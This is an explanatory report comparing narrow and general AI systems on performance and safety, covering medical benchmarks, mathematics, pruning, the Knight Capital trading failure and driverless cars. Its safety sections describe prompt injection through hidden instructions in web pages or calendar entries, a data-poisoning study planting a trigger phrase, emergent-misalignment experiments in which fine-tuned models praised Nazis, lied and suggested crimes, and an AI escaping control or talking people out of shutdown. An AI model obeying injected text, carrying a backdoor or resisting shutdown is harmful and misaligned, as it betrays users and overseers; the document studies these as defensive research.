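Goldfeder and his co-authors' main example of a successful specialised system is AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict how proteins fold. In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2 typically placed a protein's backbone to within about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method was off by 2.8 ångströms. Google DeepMind's forecasting model GraphCast (2023) is a similar case. It was trained on about four decades of weather records and beat the leading European physics-based forecast on roughly 90% of the measures its developers tested. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, whereas the physics simulation needs a supercomputer.

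AlphaFold competed with other protein programs and GraphCast with a simulation, so neither was competing with a general model. The two cases still show that broad training is unnecessary for excellent results when a field has plentiful records in a standard form and a clear measure of success. But AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped much of the protein-specific design, as Sutton would predict, and extended its predictions to DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules. Although still specialised in molecules, it beat several tools that each specialised in one type of interaction.

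The gap between specialised and general systems is narrower for medical images, because general models now accept images too. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found that GPT-5 improved greatly on the previous generation in many medical tasks, but concluded that general models were "not yet a substitute for purpose-built AI" in mammography. Mammo-CLIP, a specialist system, judged malignancy correctly in 82.3% of cases on one of the same datasets and performed significantly better than GPT-5.

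General models are catching up on broader tests of radiology. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports that GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, released in November 2023, scored 45% on that exam, and that seeing the images did not improve its accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 70% in March 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro has since reached board-level performance. Progress was uneven, since the images still made no significant difference to GPT-5.1's accuracy. An exam tests wide knowledge, where general models are strong, more than the ability to spot one faint abnormality.

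### Specialised language models

Specialised language models were first tested in finance and medicine, and general models did better in both. Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters trained on about half financial text, in March 2023. GPT-4 came out the same month and soon outperformed it on standard tests such as answering questions about company accounts. In medicine, *MedTextWeaver* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which GPT-4 beat the specialised models Meditron-7B and BioMistral-7B. The paper treats the question as settled and therefore leaves medical models out of its own tests.

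Newer comparisons make it less clear whether specialised systems do the job better. *LiveMedBench* (2026) and *MEDSYN* (2026) test models on clinical cases, and *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) uses questions about images from real experiments. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) tests whether models can detect five common findings, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed findings and false alarms.

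| Comparison | Specialised | General | Systems compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LiveMedBench* | 25.6% | 39.2% | Baichuan M3 against GPT-5.2 |
| *Science Edge Evaluation* | 25.0% | 37.3% | Average of four science models against average of 24 general ones |
| *MEDSYN*, heart and lung cases | 64.1% | 60.0% | Average of medical models against average of proprietary general ones |
| *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* | 60.6 | about 48 | New chest X-ray model against the older Gemini Ultra |

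The two wins for specialists are weak evidence that specialised systems do better. *MEDSYN* covers eight medical specialties, and the proprietary general models performed most consistently across them. The chest X-ray model was compared with a general model from 2023, and another medical model, MedGemma-4B, beat it on one of the five findings. But the wins for general models may also reflect size, because comparing a huge new model with a small fine-tuned one tests size as much as breadth. *LiveMedBench* attributes its result to the general models' much greater size and more varied training.

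A fairer test compares a specialised model with the general model it came from. *Medmarks* (2026) did this with recent medical models and found that medical training improved results on most of its datasets. But in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medically fine-tuned version of an 8-billion-parameter model did worse than its general counterpart on two tests of medical jargon, and was more overconfident about specialist terms. Fine-tuning had put too much weight on the parts of the model that respond to jargon, without reorganising what it knew.

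*Medmarks* suggests that further medical training would also improve the best general models. If so, the strongest medical system would be a general model fine-tuned for medicine, used for a narrow purpose but still broadly capable.

In law, the comparisons so far are mostly between general models. *Xpertbench* (2026) tested them on expert-level tasks and found that each had its own strengths. Claude Opus 4.6 led in law with 65.5%, while GPT-5.4 led in finance with 84.7% but scored only 42.8% in science and engineering. A firm can therefore gain by choosing a model that suits its field, even among general models. The results don't show whether a dedicated legal system would score higher than 65.5%.

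The main argument for small specialised models is that they are cheaper to run, because the computation needed for each word grows roughly in line with the number of parameters in use. On heart and lung cases in *MEDSYN*, the medical models beat open general models with about ten times as many parameters, which scored 46.2%, while using roughly a tenth of the computation. On *LiveMedBench*, the medical model MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of Google's general Gemini 2.5 Flash. Choosing MedGemma saves money only if such a low score is acceptable, and the best general model scored more than six times as high. Small models suit frequent, well-defined jobs that need only modest skill, such as sorting incoming letters, or places where data cannot leave the building.

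### Mathematics

In mathematics, general models overtook specialised systems within about a year. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both built for mathematics, together scored 28 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal result. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, enough for gold. They worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours per session. Google had given its model extra training on mathematics, so specialised training still played a part.

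In 2026, AI results went beyond competitions to research mathematics. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, which is about a century of agent time if all of them ran throughout. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

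These cases are hard to reconcile with the claim that breadth must weaken a system in demanding specialist work. A very narrow program also has a role in them. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP have versions written for Lean, a proof checker whose core checks each step against a small, fixed set of logical rules. The models supply the ideas, and Lean's check lets mathematicians trust the result without trusting the models.

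### Building a narrow system without a general one

Fine-tuned general models do well in language, and AlphaFold does well without being built on a general model. It is less clear whether a developer could train a strong narrow system from scratch for a task such as programming or legal work. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) note in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best systems for mathematics and coding also contain a lot of knowledge about Roman history and home cooking. They investigate whether some narrow skills are hard to learn without broader training.

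The researchers used an artificial puzzle. Each input has 64 bits (ones and zeros) and four switches, each linked to its own four bits. When one switch is on, the network has to work out whether the number of ones among that switch's bits is odd or even. When all four are on, it has to do this for all 16 bits together. They trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and this compound task, and 27 learned the compound task within two billion examples, typically within 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the compound task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

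The simple tasks probably help because a network can build the compound answer from them. It can work out whether each group of four is odd or even in its first layer, then combine the four answers in its second. A network trained only on the compound task has to find a pattern across all 16 positions at once, and getting part of the pattern right doesn't make its answers more accurate. Networks with only one hidden layer, which have less room to build up an answer in stages, did worse. Of these, 19 of 40 learned the compound task, and they took much longer.

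Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear how strong the effect is in real tasks. They point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a large body of text. The experiment's broader data was also fairly narrow, since it covered only the components of the compound task. A developer who knew the components of legal reasoning could train on those and leave out unrelated text such as recipes. But nobody has a full list of those components, and training on everything is a crude way to include them without knowing what they are.

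The other route is to start with a general model and cut it down. Pruning removes parts of a trained network, usually followed by some retraining to restore performance. Distillation trains a small new network to imitate the outputs of a large one. Michaud and colleagues compared both with training from scratch, first on recognising handwritten even digits. Pruning needed fewer examples to reach 97% accuracy at a given size, and only pruning could reliably reach it with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. For small models specialised in Python code, pruning Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model, took much less data than distillation or training from scratch to reach the same performance at the same size.

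But pruning did not cleanly separate the skills. After the researchers removed as many neurons as they could from the puzzle networks while keeping one compound skill, a little retraining often restored part of another skill they had meant to delete. An extra training stage that penalised the use of many neurons solved this in the puzzle. In the Python experiment, removing neurons at random worked about as well, after retraining, as removing those that seemed least important for Python, so there was apparently no separate group of Python neurons to keep. The researchers did not test the pruned digit and Python models on anything else, so the models may have kept unwanted abilities. They also used a simple pruning method and did not tune the settings of their language models.

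Pruning saves computing only for someone who already has a general model, because training one would cancel the saving. Longpre and colleagues compared fine-tuning a multilingual model with training a model from scratch on one language, using models with 2 billion parameters and testing eight languages. Fine-tuning gave better results at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens (fragments of text), depending on the language. Few specialist subjects have that much text; all of English Wikipedia is less than 10 billion tokens.

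Michaud and colleagues see two possible explanations for what general models can do. The models may have learned many separate skills, in which case developers should in principle be able to extract the few they want and build a narrow system that is just as good. Or most of the ability may come from a single method of reasoning that the models apply to everything. A system capable of expert legal work would then already have much of what it needs for chemistry, and developers could not easily remove one ability without weakening the other.

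## Whether narrow systems are safer

The safety case for narrow AI consists of four claims. People can specify what a narrow system should do and test it against that specification. They can give it only the access it needs. Attackers have fewer ways to corrupt its training data or trick it with hostile inputs. And a narrow system lacks the range of skills to act widely in the world.

The first three claims depend mostly on how engineers build and connect a system, and many of the same practices work for general models. The fourth depends on the system having only narrow abilities, and it matters most for loss of control, in which a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Narrowness helps less against accidents and misuse.

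### Specification and testing

El-Mhamdi and colleagues start from how engineers build complex software. Engineers divide it into modules, each with one job and a fixed set of ways for other parts to use it. A specification states precisely what a module should do and what it cannot safely do. Engineers can then stress-test the module, and sometimes prove mathematically that it is correct, without considering the rest of the program. For example, the function SHA-256 turns any file into a short fingerprint and does nothing else, so cryptographers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades. Almost all complex software now relies on it.

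In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre wants a similar guarantee for AI systems that act by themselves, with a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The strongest reason would be a proof. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, such as that a person can shut the program down, and Aguirre hopes AI will extend such proofs to much larger programs. The computer-checked proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 make this more realistic, but someone still has to state exactly what to prove.

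For many useful tasks, nobody can write a formal specification. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give translation, drafting emails and recommending content as examples. A formal specification is a program that checks whether another program does its job, and for some tasks even the shortest such checker probably runs to more than a million lines. For other tasks, such as moderating social media, people disagree about the right result. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest specifying who decides instead, much as constitutions specify how to make laws. In one project, WeBuildAI, donors, recipients, volunteers and the organising charity all had a say in how software distributed donated food. This approach may make decisions fairer, but it doesn't give engineers a standard for testing a translation.

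Nobody can define a tumour in terms of pixels, so even a system that only reads X-rays lacks a full specification, and its developers have to measure how often it is wrong. A narrow task makes this easier. If the system makes no serious error on 3,000 scans that are representative of a hospital's patients, its developers can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below one in 1,000. Nobody can collect a representative sample of what people might ask a general assistant to do. The estimate for the X-ray system holds only while new scans resemble those tested, which is a weakness of narrow systems when conditions change.

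### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer stated in 1974 (quoted in Seamons 2017), is that every program should have only the access its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* describes a strict way to apply it, which is to put data inside a "protected subsystem". Only the subsystem's own procedures can reach the data, and other programs can call those procedures only at designated points.

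El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend that a trained model normally get its input and the hardware it runs on, but no access to the internet, files, webcam or keyboard. This limits the damage if the model is faulty or an attacker takes it over. They concede that a model with little access can still do harm through its output. For example, if a company automatically sends the emails that a language model writes, an attacker can use the model to spread a malicious message from inbox to inbox.

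Engineers can restrict a general model's access in the same way. Attackers can hide instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

In one of their designs, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it commits to reading the calendar and emailing that one address. A malicious calendar entry can still change the wording of the email, but it can't send it to someone else or start another action. In a stricter design, one model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools.

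Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold even when an attacker fools the model, but the agent can no longer do arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they rely on current kinds of language model. This is a good argument for restricting what an agent is used for, but the underlying model can still have general abilities.

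Telling a model to stick to its job works much less well. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) instructed each of 20 models to act in turn as 21 different single-purpose assistants, then asked exam questions on unrelated subjects. In English, the largest Llama, Qwen and Gemma models they tested refused about 88% of these questions on average, but only 17% when the researchers disguised the same questions as part of the assistant's job. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Contractor (2024) found that fine-tuning was the best way to make models refuse irrelevant requests, provided that developers had varied examples of such requests. But attackers can still look for wording that gets round a learned refusal.

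### Poisoned data and hostile inputs

Poisoning means slipping examples into training data to change how the finished model behaves. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two reasons why large general models are more exposed to it.

Poisoned training examples are harder to filter out when a model has more parameters. The usual defence is to discard outliers, the examples that would change the model in unusual ways. Each training example produces an adjustment to every parameter. If a model has *D* parameters and the adjustments from clean examples typically differ from the average by 1 on each, independently, then a clean example lies about √*D* from the average. That distance is 10 for a model with 100 parameters and 1,000 for one with a million. A filter has to keep examples that far from the average, so a poisoner can shift many examples a long way in one chosen direction without any of them looking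 unusual.

The other reason is that honest web pages vary so much that malicious ones are hard to pick out. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022), an earlier theoretical paper that El-Mhamdi and Hoang co-wrote, argues that security limits how accurate a model can be, and that this limit gets tighter with more parameters and more varied data. In Hoang's experiments in *The poison of dimensionality* (2024), reducing the number of dimensions helped protect against poisoning.

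Tests on language models support only part of this argument. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

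Small models were therefore no safer against a given number of poisoned documents. How easily an attacker can plant those documents matters more. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, and almost anyone can publish that much on the web. A hospital that trains a model on its own scans is better protected because outsiders cannot easily add to them, though its staff and suppliers would still be a risk.

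Narrow systems can also limit hostile inputs. A form with five fields gives an attacker less to work with than a chatbot that accepts a whole book. But many image classifiers are very narrow, and a single picture can still fool them. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the problem as still open.

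### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a narrow program at the American trading firm Knight Capital made millions of unwanted trades, which cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

The program, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller pieces and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. If someone switched Power Peg on again, it would no longer stop when an order was complete.

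In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to replace the old code at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

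When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this on to SMARS. Senior staff saw unwanted positions building up, but their monitoring tool didn't show the limits and couldn't stop the orders. In one attempted fix, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made them run Power Peg too.

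In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and sold about $3.15 billion in others. The losses nearly bankrupted the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

SMARS was narrow in use and ability, and the rule it broke was easy to specify: never trade more shares than the customer ordered. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected it to anything that would stop trading. The case supports the advice to specify systems and limit their privileges. It also shows that owners of narrow systems don't always follow that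 advice, and that speed and access are enough for a program to do great damage.

The parts of Knight's system were also more dangerous together than separately. Power Peg did nothing while its flag was off, and the new code worked wherever the technician had installed it. The danger came from using the same flag for both. This is a problem for proposals to build broad ability out of many narrow parts, such as Aguirre's composite systems or Eric Drexler's AI services. Twenty components can form 190 pairs and many more larger groups, so testing each component alone misses most of the possible failures. Strict rules about what each component may send to the others would reduce these interactions. They might not have saved Knight, because the flag was a valid setting on all eight servers but meant something different on one of them.

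### General models fine-tuned for one job

Since 2025, researchers have found that fine-tuning a general model for one job can change its behaviour far outside that job.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and no warning about them. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which had been in the training examples. A model trained on secure code did not do this. How often the effect appears depends heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because they gave interesting results, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in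 advance.

OpenAI researchers found that the effect was not limited to code (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, but the matching sets of good advice did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than obvious ones, which is worrying because they are also harder for a company to find in its data.

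Wang and colleagues then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They found patterns associated with particular kinds of character, including one associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the ordinary GPT-4o made it misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced the bad behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched for the origin of similar patterns in a million web documents from a training collection. The closest matches included stories about villains and domination.

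According to this explanation, the effect results from broad training. The model has already learned from the web what a malicious character is like, and training on the bad examples brings that character out. A chess engine trained on bad moves would only play chess badly, because it has learned nothing about characters.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 other models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It also tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven training runs where it occurred, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried a related approach, varying the learning schedule, but found no strong runs that behaved better while learning the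 narrow task equally well.

Repairs are also less reliable than they first seemed. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment by training on 200 harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a model appear to recover after 40 examples of good financial advice. Most of this rapid recovery disappeared when they made the good answers about as long as the bad ones.

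The bad behaviour can also persist in situations that standard tests don't cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the researchers asked for answers as Python code. They trained another model on poisonous fish recipes mixed with normal recipes for other foods. It behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Even training on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code did not fully remove the problem.

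These results suggest that a company with a fine-tuned claims model should test it on requests that look like real claims, since those most resemble its training data. The model could pass a test of general safety questions and still misbehave on claims. The risk is probably small if the training examples are correct, because training on good advice or secure code did not cause the effect. But the experiments confirm that a general model fine-tuned for one task is still a general model, even if the company uses it only for that task.

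### Accidents, misuse and loss of control

Narrowing a system's task reduces the risk of accidents mainly by making testing easier. But the severity of an accident depends on what the system can affect and how quickly someone can stop it, so a very narrow program that controls an insulin pump may be more dangerous than a general assistant that only drafts letters.

Misuse depends more on what a system can do than on how many things it can do. Aguirre points out that someone who wanted to make a chemical weapon today would need to find and pay a team of chemists willing to help. A capable general model could replace that team, but a translation system with no knowledge of chemistry could not. Michaud and colleagues likewise suggest that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous abilities. Specialised biology and chemistry models are serious exceptions, because knowledge that helps researchers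 develop treatments can also help someone cause harm. Like general models, they need controls on who can use them. Aguirre warns that if a developer releases a powerful model for anyone to modify, users can probably remove its safeguards.

The strongest case for narrow systems concerns loss of control. Michaud and colleagues argue that a system needs a wide range of skills to operate on its own in the world, so a collection of narrow tools would be less likely to escape human control. They present this benefit as more speculative than the others, and nobody has tested it directly. The argument is still persuasive for a system such as a chess engine, which could not copy itself to another computer or talk someone out of switching it off. It is less persuasive for a system that specialises in breaking into computers, since a few well-chosen skills might be enough to escape control. It also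 fails for a fine-tuned general model that keeps its other abilities, and for a group of narrow systems that together have the necessary skills.

Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop SMARS, but the program did not resist them. They could have ended the trading by disconnecting SMARS from the market, and the SEC criticised Knight for not giving them clear guidance on when to do so.

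## Rare events and open environments: the limits of narrow AI

Tests of a narrow system show how it behaves on cases like those in the test. Such tests are enough when the rules of an activity determine everything that can happen, but roads, homes and hospitals keep producing situations that nobody has tested. People who favour narrow AI usually advise restricting where a system works. The main objection is that coping with surprises takes broad knowledge, and some developers of driverless cars now build on general models for that reason.

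### Closed and open worlds

A closed world is an environment whose rules fix everything that can happen in it. Chess is the standard example. The board has 64 squares, each piece moves in a fixed way, and both players see the whole position. Chess has so many possible games that a program constantly encounters positions nobody has played before. But none of them involves a new kind of piece or move, so the program can still search ahead.

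In an open world, no one can list everything that might happen. The roboticist and iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks gives the example of roads, where a car may meet a tornado, a tumbleweed or a sheet of styrofoam (*Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Hospitals are open worlds too, because a patient may have two diseases that disguise each other, or an infection that did not exist when engineers trained the AI system.

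Distribution shift happens when the cases a system handles in use differ overall from those in its training data, as when a hospital buys a new scanner that produces brighter images. The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. If there are 10,000 kinds of odd event on the road and a car encounters each kind once in a million miles, it encounters one every 100 miles on average.

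The long tail of rare cases causes trouble even when nothing has changed since training. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) point out in *Blind-Spot Mass* that a monitoring program can correctly report no shift in the data while a system does badly on rare cases that were always part of its work. Engineers can often deal with a change such as a new scanner by retraining the system on its images. For the long tail, they need either examples of a great many rare situations or a system that can handle such situations without examples.

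Many oddities are harmless. In *nuReasoning* (2026), researchers used a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find rare events in driving records and score them from 1 to 10. A strange object could score 5 or more only if it made the car do something different, such as brake.

### Brooks's argument for boxes

Brooks argued in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (IEEE Spectrum, 2021) that almost every successful use of AI either has a person somewhere in the loop or does very little harm when it fails. A search engine can return some useless results because its user chooses among them, and a stuck Roomba does little harm because its owner can pick it up.

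Brooks uses "in the loop" broadly, to include owners who rescue their vacuum cleaners and remote staff who advise a stuck car, as well as people who approve each action. This makes the rule hard to refute, since almost every machine has somebody who can help it. The rule is still useful to buyers because it prompts them to ask who will deal with failures and how much damage a failure will do if nobody does. At Knight Capital, nobody approved the orders before they went out, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

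In his later three laws, Brooks argues that unless engineers carefully limit how people use an AI system, it will have a long tail of special cases that take decades to find and fix. He also calls the fixes "AI-complete", by which he roughly means that each one requires a more powerful AI system than the one being fixed. He concludes that engineers should control where they use their systems instead of waiting until the last special case is fixed.

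Brooks's evidence for the timescale is mostly experience. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), he recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. By his account, in August 2026 the leading American company, Waymo, had a licence for about 4,000 driverless vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. By the rule of thumb in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, a robot technology needs at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and ten more for each further nine. A robot that does 500 jobs a day would fail every other day at 99.9%, and about every 20 days at 99.99%.

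Rare cases are probably only part of the reason driverless cars have taken decades to develop. Developers also had to wait for better sensors, faster chips and modern machine learning, so this history does not show how long the remaining rare cases will take to solve.

Brooks has scored his own forecasts every year since 2018, and their record on this point is mixed. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like one eight years early, although he objects that remote staff help the cars. His forecast about homes has held up better. He predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. In *House Cleaning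 My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks reported in mid-2026 that none had yet done so.

These results support his argument for boxes more than they support his timescale. Waymo operates in selected cities with detailed maps, but a company that makes home robots cannot control what people leave on their floors.

### Estimating how often something new will happen

Engineers can estimate how much of the long tail they have missed, using a method from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) introduces the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and repeats. The frequencies of the colours drawn so far add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for colours that have not yet come up.

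The Good–Turing estimate uses the colours that came up exactly once:

chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

The chance that the next event is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds recorded only once divided by the total number of events recorded. Suppose a company has logged 10,000 incidents with its delivery robots, and 300 of them are the only one of their kind. The chance is then about 300/10,000, or 3%. At 50 incidents a day, the company would see about three new kinds every two days.

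This works because an incident picked at random from the 10,000 can stand in for the next one, with the other 9,999 as the record. It is new to that record only if it is the only one of its kind, which is true of 300 of the 10,000 incidents.

The unseen share can fall very slowly as the log grows. Suppose the frequency of each kind of incident falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common kind is a hundredth as common as the most common. The company would then need to log about a million incidents, a hundred times as many, to cut the unseen share from 3% to 0.3%.

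Pal and colleagues connect the unseen share with accuracy:

accuracy = (1 − *B*) × accuracy on familiar cases + *B* × accuracy on unfamiliar cases

If 3% of a system's cases are unfamiliar, and it is right on 99.9% of familiar cases but only 80% of unfamiliar ones, its overall accuracy is about 99.3%, but the unfamiliar cases account for about 86% of its mistakes.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a "kind" of incident. "Person in the road" and "person in the road carrying a mirror" may or may not be the same kind. Pal and colleagues saw this in data from motion sensors worn during everyday activities. They counted 14 kinds of case when they sorted by activity alone, and 78 when they also sorted by the sensor's tilt and how vigorously the person moved. With more kinds and the same amount of data, a larger share of cases had too few examples. An engineer can therefore get a reassuring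 figure by using broad categories.

In hospital data covering only 275 admissions, an estimated 95% of cases belonged to diagnosis groups with fewer than five examples. That figure is due more to the small sample than to how common each diagnosis is in hospitals.

The estimate is also unreliable when the unseen share is tiny. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate that share to within a given percentage of its true value for every possible distribution. Good–Turing works better when there are many rare kinds than when their frequencies drop quickly. If no kind of incident appears exactly once in the company's log, the formula estimates the unseen share as zero, but new kinds may still occur.

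Finally, the method assumes that each incident is an independent draw from an unchanging mixture. Distribution shift violates this assumption, as do events that affect many machines at once, such as the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when Waymo's remote staff fell behind with requests from cars at dark traffic signals. The estimate also leaves out harm. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each kind of case by how serious its consequences would be, but the weights for kinds nobody has seen have to be guesses.

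### The operational design domain

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of specified conditions in which engineers have designed it to work. The standard definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes, includes limits on place, time of day and surroundings, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. For example, a shuttle's domain might be three named streets, in daylight, below 30 km/h, with no snow.

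Engineers cannot list every situation a car might meet, but if its domain is limited to three streets in daylight, they can try to test all the important ones. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) describes this as cutting off the long tail of rare situations at the point where the hazards left out are unlikely enough to be an acceptable risk. The car must also be able to detect that it is leaving its domain, for instance because snow has started to fall, and stop safely.

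Regulators have adopted the idea. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that such systems must drive at least as well as a competent human. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, says the draft required manufacturers to describe the domain, including its geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

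Boxes work best where one organisation controls the whole site. Brooks's company Robust.AI has mobile robots in warehouses and factories across North America, and he says they need no remote operators. If a robot goes the wrong way, a worker can grab and redirect it. Brooks also says a Sawyer robot made by his previous company ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory, the equivalent of four years without a break. He sells such machines, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the contrast with driverless taxis and their support crews is still striking. A warehouse manager can keep the floor clear and train everyone who works there, which nobody can do for a city.

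Restricting an AI system to conditions it can handle makes it less useful. Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors has since closed, suspended its early service in San Francisco at any hint of fog, which is common there. Brooks warns that a city that relied on driverless taxis would have a serious problem if they stopped in bad weather while human drivers carried on. This loss of usefulness is greatest in care for elderly people, who need help at home with getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. Brooks knows of no robot that does even one of these jobs reliably, and a home is much harder to control than a warehouse.

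Even when developers keep a self-driving car out of snow and off unmapped streets, it still has to deal with the variety of other people's behaviour. In November 2025 Brooks stood in front of a Waymo outside his house to stop it squeezing past a lorry whose driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round.

### Whether surprises need general knowledge

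Although Brooks is a leading advocate of keeping AI in boxes, he accepts that people use general abilities learned outside driving, such as knowing how deliveries work, to handle unexpected circumstances on the road. He adds that a system without such abilities has to be trained for every one of the "million 'long tail events'". This is the central objection to narrow AI in open worlds.

*A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) finds that driving models perform sharply worse in rare events such as temporary construction zones or extreme weather. It argues that collecting more data will not solve this, because these events happen too rarely for anyone to record enough examples. A system that can reason could handle rare events without those examples. If it saw a car coming the wrong way, for instance, it could infer that something was wrong further ahead and slow down.

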